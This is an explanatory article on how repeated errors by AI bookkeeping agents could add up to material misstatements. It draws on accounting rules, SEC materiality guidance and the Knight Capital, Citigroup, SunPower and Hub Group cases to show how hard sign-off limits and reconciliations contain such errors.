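# Accounting errors by AI agents: how they become material misstatements, and how sign-off limits contain them

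## How company books work and when an error is material

A company's published accounts are totals of many thousands of small records, and a mistake in the records can carry through to the figures that investors and lenders rely on. Clerks and fixed software used to make nearly all of those records. Companies now also give the work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools such as accounting and payment systems. An AI agent can classify a purchase, post it to the books, compare the books with the bank statement and prepare the payment. It works much faster than a clerk, so an error that it repeats can add up to a large amount before anyone checks. The harm depends on ordinary accounting practice, most of which is older than AI. That practice determines how errors pass through the books, how large they must be to count as material, and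 which checks can stop them.

### One invoice, from receipt to published accounts

Printing Plus is a small invented company in *3.5 Use Journal Entries to Record Transactions and Post to T-Accounts*, a chapter of a free accounting textbook from OpenStax. On January 5 it buys equipment for $3,500, and the supplier's invoice is due within the month. The bookkeeper records the purchase in a journal entry, a record of equal debits and credits to named accounts. Debit and credit mean little more than left column and right column. Debits increase assets and expenses, while credits increase debts, revenue and the owners' stake. So the entry debits Equipment by $3,500 and credits Accounts Payable, the account for money owed to suppliers, by the same amount. When the company pays on January 18, another entry debits Accounts Payable and credits Cash. This clears the debt and leaves the company with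 $3,500 more in equipment and $3,500 less in cash.

Each line of each entry then goes into the general ledger, the full set of the company's accounts, where each account has a running balance. At the end of January the bookkeeper lists all the balances in a trial balance and adds up the debit and credit columns. For Printing Plus, both total $34,000.

At the end of each month, the company completes, checks and corrects its books, a process called the month-end close. Part of this is reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same thing, such as the ledger and the bank statement, and explaining every difference. Another part is recording events for which no document has arrived. OpenStax's *4.2 Discuss the Adjustment Process and Illustrate Common Types of Adjusting Entries* points out that nobody sends an invoice when a machine wears or staff use up paper. A bill for January's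 electricity may also not arrive until February. The bookkeeper has to work out these amounts, sometimes by estimate. If the new equipment should last five years, the bookkeeper spreads its cost at $700 a year and records about $58 of depreciation for January.

The company prepares two statements from the closed ledger. The income statement subtracts the period's expenses from its revenue to give profit. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on the closing date. The equipment appears on the balance sheet, and its cost reaches the income statement only as the monthly expense of $58. If the company had spent the same $3,500 on repairs, the full amount would have been an expense at once and come out of January's profit.

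The choice of account therefore affects profit. Before the closing adjustments, Printing Plus has January revenue of $9,500 and expenses of $3,900, so its profit is $5,600. The table shows several mistakes in those books, each introduced separately.

| Mistake | Total debits | Total credits | January profit before adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $34,000 | $34,000 | $5,600 |
| Equipment debited at $5,300, supplier credited at $3,500 | $35,800 | $34,000 | $5,600 |
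| $5,300 entered on both sides | $35,800 | $35,800 | $5,600, with equipment and debts $1,800 too high |
| Purchase posted twice | $37,500 | $37,500 | $5,600, with equipment and debts $3,500 too high |
| January's $300 utility payment dated February | $34,000 | $34,000 | $5,900 |
| Equipment posted as a repair expense | $34,000 | $34,000 | $2,100 |

Double entry exposes only the mistake that makes debits and credits unequal. Every other row balances, including the one that cuts the month's profit by more than half. The gap in the unbalanced row is $1,800, which divides evenly by nine. OpenStax's *3.6 Prepare a Trial Balance* gives this as a sign that someone has swapped two digits.

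Reconciliation would find some of the remaining errors. The bank statement shows a $300 payment in January that is missing from the ledger, and the supplier's statement would not match a doubled or inflated debt. A purchase posted to the wrong account is harder to find, because no outside party records which account the company should have used. Someone has to read the invoice and know what the purchase was. Myers (2020), in *Study tips*, an article for trainee accountants, works through a similar error, in which £10,000 of new machinery was posted to maintenance and repairs. The correction takes two lines once someone has found the error. Classifying purchases is the sort of task that companies give to AI agents.

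### When an error is material

Large companies' books always contain some errors. Accounting rules allow for this and focus on whether a misstatement is material, meaning that the error or omission is large or important enough to affect a reasonable investor's judgment. Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information available.

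*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejects the use of a percentage alone to decide whether an error is material. In it, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set out how they read the law. The bulletin is the best-known response to a long-standing practice among many accountants of treating an error as immaterial if it was below 5% of the item in question, often profit. In the staff's example, a company's errors together overstate net income by 4%, and management and the auditor leave the figures alone because nothing is misstated by more than 5%. The staff reject this reasoning, writing that a percentage may serve as a first step but that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

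According to the bulletin, a small error may well be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in the earnings trend, or makes the company appear to have met analysts' forecasts that it missed. The same goes for an error that affects compliance with a loan agreement or regulation, raises managers' pay, conceals an unlawful transaction, or falls in a part of the business that management has singled out as important. The staff also consider whether the item can be measured exactly. A small error is easier to excuse in a forecast of unpaid customer debts, which can only be estimated within a range, than in an invoice, which has one right amount. The staff add that this list is not complete.

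This is why materiality remains a judgment. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, considered a general formula but rejected it, reasoning that only people who know all the facts about a company can decide what is material. As a result, two competent accountants may disagree, and a manager with a bonus at stake can argue for the answer that protects it.

That room is narrower for large errors than for small ones. KPMG's handbook *Accounting changes and error corrections* (2025) reproduces a 2022 statement by Paul Munter of the SEC's accounting office. His staff kept meeting companies that used the bulletin in reverse, arguing that a large error was immaterial because of its circumstances. Munter thought this argument gets harder to sustain as the error grows. KPMG allows exceptions, such as a large misclassification that is small relative to the line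 items it affects and changes no key ratio, loan term or bonus. Regulators are still refining the practice. *FRC issues guidance on applying materiality in corporate reporting* (Umesh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's Financial Reporting Council issued new guidance on applying materiality.

How large an error looks depends on what it is measured against. A hypothetical distributor has revenue of $200 million a year and, because its margins are thin, a true pre-tax profit of $4 million. Its AI agent records 1,200 freight bills of $500 each as equipment instead of expense, and no single bill is large enough for anyone to stop the close. The income statement therefore omits $600,000 of costs, and reported profit, ignoring depreciation, is $4.6 million. The error looks negligible at 0.3% of revenue, but it is 15% of profit.

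If the agent had misposted only 300 of them, the error would be $150,000, or 3.75% of profit, which is below the old rule-of-thumb threshold. But if the company's bank requires a yearly profit of at least $4.1 million, the true profit of $4 million breaks the loan agreement, and the reported $4.15 million conceals a breach the bank would want to know about.

### How small errors add up

Accountants must therefore look at each error alone and then at all of them together. They may not simply let overstatements and understatements cancel. If revenue is materially too high, the accounts are misleading even when expenses are too high by the same amount and profit is correct. In a KPMG example, a finance chief finds six errors during the close, with a net effect on profit of $500. Three of them are in revenue and total $52,500, which is significant for that company's revenue, and the company concludes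 that they are material together.

Errors also accumulate over time. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that records $20 too much expense every year, which creates a false debt on its balance sheet that reaches $100 after five years. The "rollover" method measures only this year's error, $20, so a company can leave the same small error uncorrected every year indefinitely. The "iron curtain" method measures the amount needed to correct the closing balance sheet, $100. The SEC staff require companies to use both methods and to adjust their accounts if either figure is material.

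Removing the whole $100 in year five fixes that year's $20 error but also puts $80 of earlier years' corrections into year five's results. If that $80 is material to year five, the company must correct the earlier years' figures instead, even though no single earlier year was materially wrong. It can do so the next time it presents those years. But if an error was material to accounts already published, the company must reissue them as soon as practicable, which is a full restatement.

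An AI agent that makes the same $500 misjudgment on every freight bill produces the pattern these rules are meant to catch, but it may build up in weeks the error that the SEC's example spreads over five years. In December 2026, the US audit regulator issued staff guidance on how auditors should accumulate the misstatements they identify (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB issues guidance on auditors’ treatment of misstatements*).

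### What an AI agent changes

Accounting software has posted entries automatically for decades. A fixed program follows rules that a person wrote in advance, such as recording every bill from a certain trucking company as freight expense. It handles identical bills the same way every time. When a bill fits no rule, a well-built program stops or puts the item in a holding account for a person to sort out. Its mistakes can be very large, but an engineer can find the faulty line of code and work out every entry it affected.

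An AI agent gets a goal and chooses its own steps. When told to record a bill, it may read the document, search the ledger for similar purchases, open the contract and then post the entry. Given the same bill again, it may search differently and choose another account. If the bill does not state which month the service covers, the agent may infer one, and the resulting entry will still balance and look correct. This flexibility also makes agents useful, because they can read invoice layouts that nobody wrote a rule for and notice that a bill covers two months. But a successful test is weaker evidence about later runs than it would be for a fixed program.

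The money at risk from such errors follows from a short formula:

**exposure = errors per hour × average amount per error × hours until detection**

Suppose the distributor's agent posts 40 bills an hour, day and night, and gets one in twenty wrong, which is two errors an hour. If each error is $500 and the close reveals them after 600 hours (25 days), the exposure is 2 × $500 × 600 = $600,000, the same 15% of profit as before. If someone finds the problem within 24 hours, the exposure is at most $24,000, or 0.6% of profit.

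A clerk with the same error rate who posts 10 bills an hour for 160 hours a month makes half an error an hour, which adds up to $40,000 of errors a month. The agent's exposure is fifteen times as large only because it works faster and runs around the clock. It would have to be far more accurate than the clerk to do no more damage between one close and the next.

The formula is rough because it assumes a steady error rate, and an average can hide a single payment with three extra zeros. It also treats wrong entries and wrong payments alike, though a company can reverse an entry in minutes and may never recover a payment. Most importantly, it adds up gross amounts, as if no errors offset each other.

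Small errors often do not cancel out. If each of the 1,200 errors were independent of the others and equally likely to raise or lower profit by $500, many would cancel. The typical net effect (the standard deviation) would grow with the square root of the number of errors, so it would be $500 × √1,200, or about $17,000, which is 0.4% of the distributor's profit. But when all 1,200 errors raise profit, as the freight bill errors did, none cancel and the net effect is $600,000, about 35 times as much.

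Errors that cancel in the profit total may still leave individual accounts wrong, which companies can't ignore under the rule against netting. Some errors, such as two payments to the wrong suppliers, don't cancel. Cancelling also assumes that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption for an AI agent. Its errors may share one cause, such as an ambiguous instruction or a wrong precedent in the ledger that it copies each time. Once a reviewer recognizes the pattern in repeated errors, a single search can find every instance, whereas scattered errors need checking one by one. But the reviewer has to come across the pattern first, and if one in twenty entries is wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no errors.

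### The controls that stand in the way

Internal control over financial reporting is the set of checks a company runs to prevent or detect misstatements in its accounts. US auditors examine those checks under *AS 2201*, a standard from the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It distinguishes preventive controls, which aim to stop an error from occurring, from detective controls, which aim to find one that already has. A rule that blocks a second invoice with the same number is a preventive control, while a bank reconciliation is a detective one. In the formula, prevention lowers the number of errors per hour and detection reduces the number of hours.

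Under the PCAOB standard, a gap in these checks can be a material weakness even when the accounts are not materially misstated. A material weakness is a control failure that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. Bloomberg Tax's *Financial Software Firm FactSet to Tackle Accounting Weakness* (2026) reports that FactSet told investors in January 2026 it was still fixing a material weakness in some of its IT processes. An AI agent that posts entries without adequate checks could create a material weakness even if every entry so far has been correct.

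Segregation of duties is the rule that whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. For AI agents, the rule applies to write access, which is permission to change records or move money. An agent that can both draft and release a payment can do so without anyone else checking its assumptions. Having another copy of the same model approve the payment may not help much, since both copies could read an unclear invoice the same way.

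Limits on amounts can be hard or soft. A hard limit is enforced by software, and the person or agent doing the work cannot override it. For example, a payment system might refuse any transfer above $10,000 until a named manager approves it. The $10,000 is a sign-off threshold, an amount or condition above which an action waits for a named person's approval. A soft warning is an alert that the person or agent doing the work can dismiss. Neither would have caught the distributor's freight bills if it checked only individual amounts, because each bill was for $500. A limit on the running total for the day, or for one account, might have caught them.

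## Knight Capital and Citigroup: errors sent to market by computer

Securities firms used fast software for much of their work years before AI agents existed, and it cost some of them large sums when that software repeated an error. In August 2012, the order system of Knight Capital, a US broker, bought and sold billions of dollars of shares nobody had ordered. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London typed a number into the wrong field and entered an order to sell $444 billion of shares instead of $58 million. Neither case involved AI. Regulators examined the controls in both cases one by one, so their findings show which limits stopped the orders and which did not.

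### Knight's forgotten code

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case against the firm. Knight's router took each customer order, called a parent order, and split it into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The router was supposed to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order.

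Knight stopped using Power Peg, an old function in its router, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted filled shares to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if switched on again, no matter how many shares it had already traded.

In late July 2012, Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

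On August 1 the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The average trade was for about 100 shares and lost about $115, so a check on the size of single orders would not have caught the error.

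Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account for trades that the systems could not match to a customer order. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when volume was heavy. Knight's technology staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers went back to running the old code, so further customer orders set off Power Peg there too.

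### The rule that should have stopped the orders

A US rule against this kind of accident, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), was already in force. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 and gave brokers until July 2011 to comply, later extending the deadline for some parts to November 2011. A broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a preset limit on total exposure. It must also reject orders that, individually or over a short period, look wrong in price or size or seem to duplicate others. These checks must run automatically before the order reaches the exchange.

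The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, uses an example to explain why speed matters. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Some firms asked to count only completed trades toward the limit. The SEC disagreed because exposure can build up too quickly, and told brokers to count orders as soon as they enter them. It allowed a discount for orders unlikely to be filled, as long as the broker keeps checking the model behind the discount. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) also ruled out "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets a bad order through and immediately tries to cancel it. A broker may raise a limit after orders have hit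 it, but it must follow its supervisory procedures and record its reasons.

Knight had several limits, but none could halt the router. Its checks for erroneous orders ran before orders reached the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A price cap did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened for the day's first auction, including the 212. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

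The firm knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies. But when its compliance staff reviewed the firm against the new rule, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill. It repaired that system but did not look for similar gaps elsewhere.

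In the SEC's view, a simple double-check of the software installation could have prevented the event. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was much larger, costing shareholders 70% of their equity and forcing Knight to accept a rescue by other firms.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London trading arm had hard limits that partly worked. On May 2, 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. One of the tools for building such a basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order-entry system directly, which accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets.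 Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created 349 stock orders worth $444 billion in total.

The trader checked the basket's value, but in a field that depended on a price feed that was down. Without a price, the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, counted 65 hard blocks and 646 soft warnings among them (*Final Notice*, 2024). The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and picked the override without scrolling down, which dismissed all 646 soft warnings at once. The trader then clicked OK in a final box that asked for confirmation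 of the remaining orders and gave their total value, about $196 billion.

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks rejected at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained open until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
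| Exchanges executed before the cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The amount sold was much smaller than the amount sent because the trading program cut each order into slices and spread them over the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

The teams responsible for catching such errors missed this one. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave. The desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders, even while it phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why the market had dropped. Another team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

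The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking a risk screen for another reason. The trader expected a position of plus $1.075 billion, but the screen showed minus $800 million. Cancelling the orders took several attempts, and the last order stopped at 9:10:30, about 14 minutes after selling began.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA (2024) noted that the firm did not dispute its findings. The PRA's fine covered four years of weak trading controls as well as the events of that morning.

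### Hard blocks and soft warnings on one screen

Citigroup's pop-up showed one trader both hard blocks and soft warnings for the same error at the same time. The hard blocks stopped 56% of the basket by value, while the soft warnings stopped none of it.

The trader clicked through the warnings partly because they were poorly designed, which the FCA criticized at length. The most useful soft warning, set to appear when a whole basket exceeded $100 million, was at the bottom of the list and could not show the basket's value because it lacked price data. The FCA thinks that well-designed pop-ups do make traders pause and review an order. But the trader also clicked through the final confirmation box, which had none of these faults and showed the correct total, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

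Traders may dismiss pop-up warnings more out of habit than because of the layout. The PRA describes a November 2020 incident in which a trader on the same business line closed the same type of pop-up and sent orders with the wrong price limits. The trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had warned a few months earlier that nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode the soft limits. The case shows that soft warnings can fail completely, but it can't show how often they do, because regulators publish notices about warnings that failed, while a trader who reads a warning and cancels the order leaves no public record.

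The hard blocks also had a serious gap, because they applied to each stock order separately. The main one rejected any order above $2 billion. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million, more than eleven times the value of the entire basket the trader meant to trade. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the basket total since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have cancelled every order.

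Citigroup added that block in London 11 days after the accident and also cut the limit on single orders to $250 million. The lower limit would not have been enough alone, since 291 orders of just under $250 million could still add up to nearly $73 billion. It would have helped even less at Knight, where the trades were for 100 shares each. Neither firm had a hard limit on the total in the place where the error occurred, though both had something like it in another part of the business.

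A limit on the total also has to be reasonably close to the size of normal business. With a hard block at $4 billion and a soft one at $100 million, stopping a mistaken $3 billion sale would still depend on the trader reading the pop-up. Firms presumably leave such a wide gap because a tight hard limit would also block large genuine orders.

Hard limits can also weaken over time. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved by more than 5%. In March 2020 it raised that threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the 2022 accident, in which the control suspended only eight orders. In January 2021 a software bug switched off a check for duplicate orders. The bug went unnoticed until May, when the firm's router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock and the exchange spotted the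 problem. The PRA also found that traders on another desk had themselves changed a maximum order size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval.

### How far the comparison with bookkeeping goes

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted positions or sales | about $6.65 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Time until the orders stopped | about 45 minutes | about 14 minutes |
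| Growth per minute | about $148 million | about $101 million |
| Loss | more than $460 million | $48 million |
| Loss per minute | about $10.2 million | about $3.5 million |
| First missed warning | 89 minutes before the market opened | less than a minute before selling began |
| Limit on the total | $2 million, not connected to the router | $100 million, soft |

The two errors grew at fairly similar speeds, but Knight's ran for about three times as long. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, while Citigroup lost 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold. Knight did badly on both speed and detection time in the exposure formula.

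An AI agent with write access to a ledger is in much the same position as Knight's router. It is the last step before the record changes, so checks on incoming invoices do not catch errors the agent introduces. Comparing inputs with outputs would help in both settings. Knight had no such check when its router turned 212 orders into 4 million trades. A company can count the bills it receives and the entries its agent posts, and stop the agent if the counts diverge.

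The comparison is weaker for reversing errors, because a trade has another party, who may have good reason to keep it. After Knight's losses, SEC chair Mary Schapiro declined to let exchanges cancel more trades than their existing rules allowed. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* quotes her as seeing no good reason to "socialize the losses" from the firm's technology mistakes. Fortune (2022) reported that Nasdaq Stockholm likewise saw no reason to cancel the trades made during Citigroup's accident. A bookkeeper can reverse an entry without an outsider's consent, so it is reasonable to post first and correct later until the accounts are published. But the SEC's staff forbid the equivalent in markets. Payments are closer to trades, as Citibank learned from its mistaken payments in 2020.

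Ledger errors are also much harder to notice. At both firms, staff could see within minutes that something was wrong, because prices moved and large positions appeared on their screens. A freight bill recorded as equipment does not move prices or prompt a call from an exchange, so it may stay in the books for months. About every four seconds, Knight lost as much as the distributor's agent misposted in 25 days, but its total loss was too large to stay hidden.

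Limits on amounts work best against errors in amounts. Citigroup's basket was thousands of times too large, but each misposted freight bill was for the right amount and simply went to the wrong account. A limit on the running total might interrupt the postings, but a person would still have to read the bills to see what was wrong. Delaying a ledger entry usually does less harm than delaying a market order, because prices can move while the order waits. Since an entry can usually wait until the next morning, a company can set its hard limits much closer to normal activity than Citigroup's $4 billion limit was.

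## SunPower and Hub Group: what a misstatement costs

In 2026, two US companies told investors to stop relying on accounts they had published. SunPower, which installs home solar panels, had counted some of its revenue twice. Hub Group, a freight company, had recorded less than it owed for transport. Both errors remained in the books for months before anyone reported them, and Hub Group was still correcting its accounts in November.

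### SunPower's double bookings

Today's SunPower is a newer company that bought several businesses out of the original SunPower's bankruptcy and later took its name. One of those businesses, Blue Raven Solar, kept its books in a system called Albatross. On April 14, 2026, SunPower (2026) published audited 2025 revenue of $300 million, $8.757 million less than the total from its four quarterly reports. It attributed the difference to double bookings in Albatross, which it has since retired.

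Debits and credits still match when a sale is recorded twice, so the error is as easy to miss as the doubled purchase at Printing Plus. It overstates revenue and accounts receivable, the money customers owe, which then includes a debt that no customer will pay. SunPower's *Form 10-Q/A*, the amended report for the first nine months of 2025, removed $7.7 million of receivables that the company had double-counted or recorded in the wrong period.

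SunPower had about 11,500 jobs in 2025, with average revenue of roughly $26,000. If the jobs entered twice were average in size, there were about 340 of them. Like the distributor's freight bills, each was too small for a limit on single amounts to catch. A block on second entries for the same job number could have caught them, as could a monthly comparison of finished jobs with billed jobs.

The audit changed much more than revenue. SunPower said that 40 audit adjustments removed $20.7 million from its balance sheet. That matches the increase in its operating loss from $6.2 million in the quarterly reports to $26.9 million after the audit.

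| Correction to 2025 | Amount | Share of audited revenue | Share of audited operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double bookings | $8.8 million | 2.9% | 33% |
| Everything else | $11.9 million | 4.0% | 44% |
| Total | $20.7 million | 6.9% | 77% |

The split is rough because it assumes that the doubled sales had no costs recorded with them, and they may well have had some. Gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) fell by only $0.2 million on SunPower's own adjusted measure, which leaves out share-based pay, amortization and one-time acquisition costs. If the doubled sales did have costs recorded, the double bookings explain less than a third of the loss, and the other adjustments explain more.

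SunPower's chief executive, T.J. Rodgers, called the audited results "reasonably close" to the earlier reports. That is fair for revenue. Rodgers relied on an adjusted measure for operating income, which was a third lower in the audited results, at $7.3 million instead of $10.9 million. Under standard accounting rules, the operating loss was more than four times the figure first reported to investors.

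The quarterly figures were less accurate. For the third quarter, SunPower had reported revenue of $70.0 million and direct costs of $38.0 million, and both were about $5.5 million too high. Correcting them changed gross profit by only $16,000. The rule against netting exists for cases like this, where a manager who watched only gross profit would have seen nothing wrong. The two errors were similar in size partly by chance, since $2.2 million of the excess cost belonged to inventory sold a quarter earlier.

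Some of the errors affected only timing. SunPower cut revenue by $11.3 million for the first nine months but by only $8.8 million for the full year, so about $2.5 million of revenue moved into the fourth quarter. If a company records a sale a month early and doesn't record it again, the total is right by the end of the year, but a sale recorded twice inflates the total until somebody removes the duplicate.

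SunPower published the first affected quarterly report on May 19, 2025, and withdrew it 330 days later in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice of an important event. Quarterly reports are unaudited, and the errors came to light in the annual audit. The company had already disclosed material weaknesses in its controls. It blamed the errors on them and, in its later amended report, ruled out fraud. The fault may have begun before 2025. In a May letter to shareholders, SunPower (2026) placed the double booking at Blue Raven "prior to acquisition", but the purchase closed in September 2024, which is hard to reconcile with an error in 2025 revenue.

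SunPower's double bookings averaged about $24,000 a day in 2025. Knight Capital's router lost more in an average minute than SunPower double-booked all year. In terms of the exposure formula, SunPower's error accumulated slowly and became material because it ran for so long.

### Hub Group's missing transport costs

A freight company often knows that a carrier has delivered a load before the carrier's bill arrives. It records an estimated cost and an equal debt, then reduces both if the bill turns out smaller. Hub Group's error appeared in reductions of this general kind. On February 5, 2026, the company announced that it had understated its transport costs and accounts payable in the first nine months of 2025, and that the reductions connected with the error came to $77 million (Hub Group, 2026).

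That is about 2% of the $3.7 billion of revenue that Hub Group expected for the year. It is the total of the reductions, and the misstatement may be smaller because some of them may have been justified. The company could not estimate how much cost it would have to put back. News reports missed this distinction, and FreightWaves' *Shares of Hub Group tank on accounting error* described a $77 million understatement.

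As with the hypothetical distributor's freight bills, transport costs were missing from the income statement. Hub Group expected no change to its cash for any period, so a bank reconciliation would have helped little. Someone had to compare the payables with the carriers' statements or ask for the evidence behind each reduction.

Hub Group found the error while preparing its year-end accounts. In its *Form 8-K* (2026), dated May 11, the company also withdrew its annual accounts for 2023 and 2024. A review under its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, had found transactions that were "prematurely or incorrectly recognized or not adequately supported". Investors had been relying on the 2023 accounts for more than 26 months, and an outside auditor had approved them. Hub Group did not explain in either announcement who or what made the wrong entries, so the cause could have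 been a bad estimate, a system fault or something worse.

### What it costs to restate

Shareholders bore the first cost. FreightWaves reported that Hub Group's shares were down 19% at midday on the day after the February announcement. The error may not explain the whole drop, since the same release delayed the company's results and reported a 10% fall in fourth-quarter freight brokerage volumes. But a drop of that size, for an error with no effect on cash, suggests that investors also trusted the company's other figures less.

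Hub Group then began a review, which started with nine months of accounts and by May covered three years. Its finance chief and operating chief left that month, and FreightWaves' *Hub Group CFO, COO depart following accounting error* quotes the company as linking changes in its leadership to the review. The interim finance chief now earns $175,000 a month plus a $1.25 million retention payment, according to secwatch.observer's *Hub Group reports preliminary H1 2026 revenue $1.7-1.8B, expects operating loss* (2026), a machine-written summary of a company filing. Together, these come to about $2.6 million from mid-September to the end of the contract in April 2027. Hub Group would have paid a finance chief anyway, though probably not on those terms. It has chosen a permanent successor, who takes over only after the company files its 2025 annual report.

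Auditors have to start again on periods that everyone thought were finished. According to SunPower's letter, its figures came from six IT systems, two of them obsolete, and the auditors made 390 formal requests for information. Rodgers wrote that they wanted outside evidence for nine installation steps on each of the year's jobs. He also wrote that finance costs "ballooned", although SunPower gave no amount and would have paid for an annual audit anyway. Its finance chief resigned, and Rodgers took on the role for about a month.

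An AI agent could make this stage easier by saving the document and the reason behind every entry, so that an auditor could trace a year of postings fairly quickly. If it saved only the entries, it could make the stage harder, because staff would have to rebuild the evidence job by job, as SunPower did.

While the work continues, the company misses reporting deadlines. By November, Hub Group owed investors its 2025 annual report and three quarterly reports for 2026. A Nasdaq panel agreed to keep its shares listed if it filed all four by December 31, according to secwatch.observer's *Hub Group wins Nasdaq panel approval to stay listed* (2026). The company could not promise to meet that date, and the panel cannot extend it beyond March 12, 2027. SunPower was much quicker and amended its first two quarterly reports within five weeks of withdrawing them. It had the advantage that its audit had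 already settled the year's figures, whereas Hub Group made its announcement before it knew how large the error was.

Lawsuits quickly follow a fall in the share price. Bleichmar Fonti & Auld's *HUBG Investor Losses* (2026), a law firm's notice to shareholders, announced in August that investors had filed a class action against Hub Group. They accuse the company of misleading them about its revenue, transport costs and internal controls. These are allegations, and a company that has said its accounts were materially misstated can still argue that it did not mislead anyone on purpose.

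Since late 2023, US exchanges have required listed companies to recover executive bonuses that were based on misstated figures, whether or not the executive was at fault. The rule covers bonuses received in the three financial years before the company had to restate. If a finance chief received $400,000 for reaching a profit target, and the corrected profit would have earned only $250,000, the company must recover $150,000. An executive whose bonus depends on profit therefore has a personal interest in the entries an AI agent posts, even if the executive never sees them.

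Borrowing gets harder because lenders rely on the same accounts. Hub Group had to renegotiate its credit agreement to get more time to deliver its financial statements. The new deadline, November 30, was a month before the Nasdaq deadline, which the company was already unsure of meeting. The lenders also let it add restatement costs back to the profit measure in the agreement, which a borrower has little reason to request unless those costs are significant.

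Late filing made it harder for SunPower to raise new money. A company that has filed its reports on time for a year can use a short form to sell new shares quickly. SunPower had lost that option and expected to rely on other kinds of finance until it qualified again. It had $5.1 million of unrestricted cash at the end of September 2025 and warned of substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business. Recurring losses caused most of that trouble.

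Many of these costs depend more on how long the restatement takes than on the size of the error. Hub Group keeps paying for interim management, extra audit work and talks with lenders until its restatement is finished. A company that can list every entry an error affected will finish sooner, so it helps to give each AI agent its own login and keep its postings searchable.

### How common restatements are

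US-listed companies made 391 restatements in 2025, down 18% from 477 the year before, according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*. Only 2020 had fewer in the 20 years of data. The most common issue was accounting for debt and equity, at 27% of cases, which includes deciding whether an instrument the company issued is one or the other. Revenue recognition, meaning when and how much revenue to record, came second at 14%. The largest companies made about a quarter of all restatements, their highest share since 2019.

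One mistake shared by many companies can sharply change the annual number of restatements. In 2021, more than 1,000 restatements came from SPACs, shell companies that list on an exchange to buy a private business. Many had classified warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, as equity, and SEC staff pointed out that warrants were often liabilities. By 2025, the number of SPAC restatements had fallen to 13. People made that error, but the same pattern is likely if many companies give the same classification question to the same AI model.

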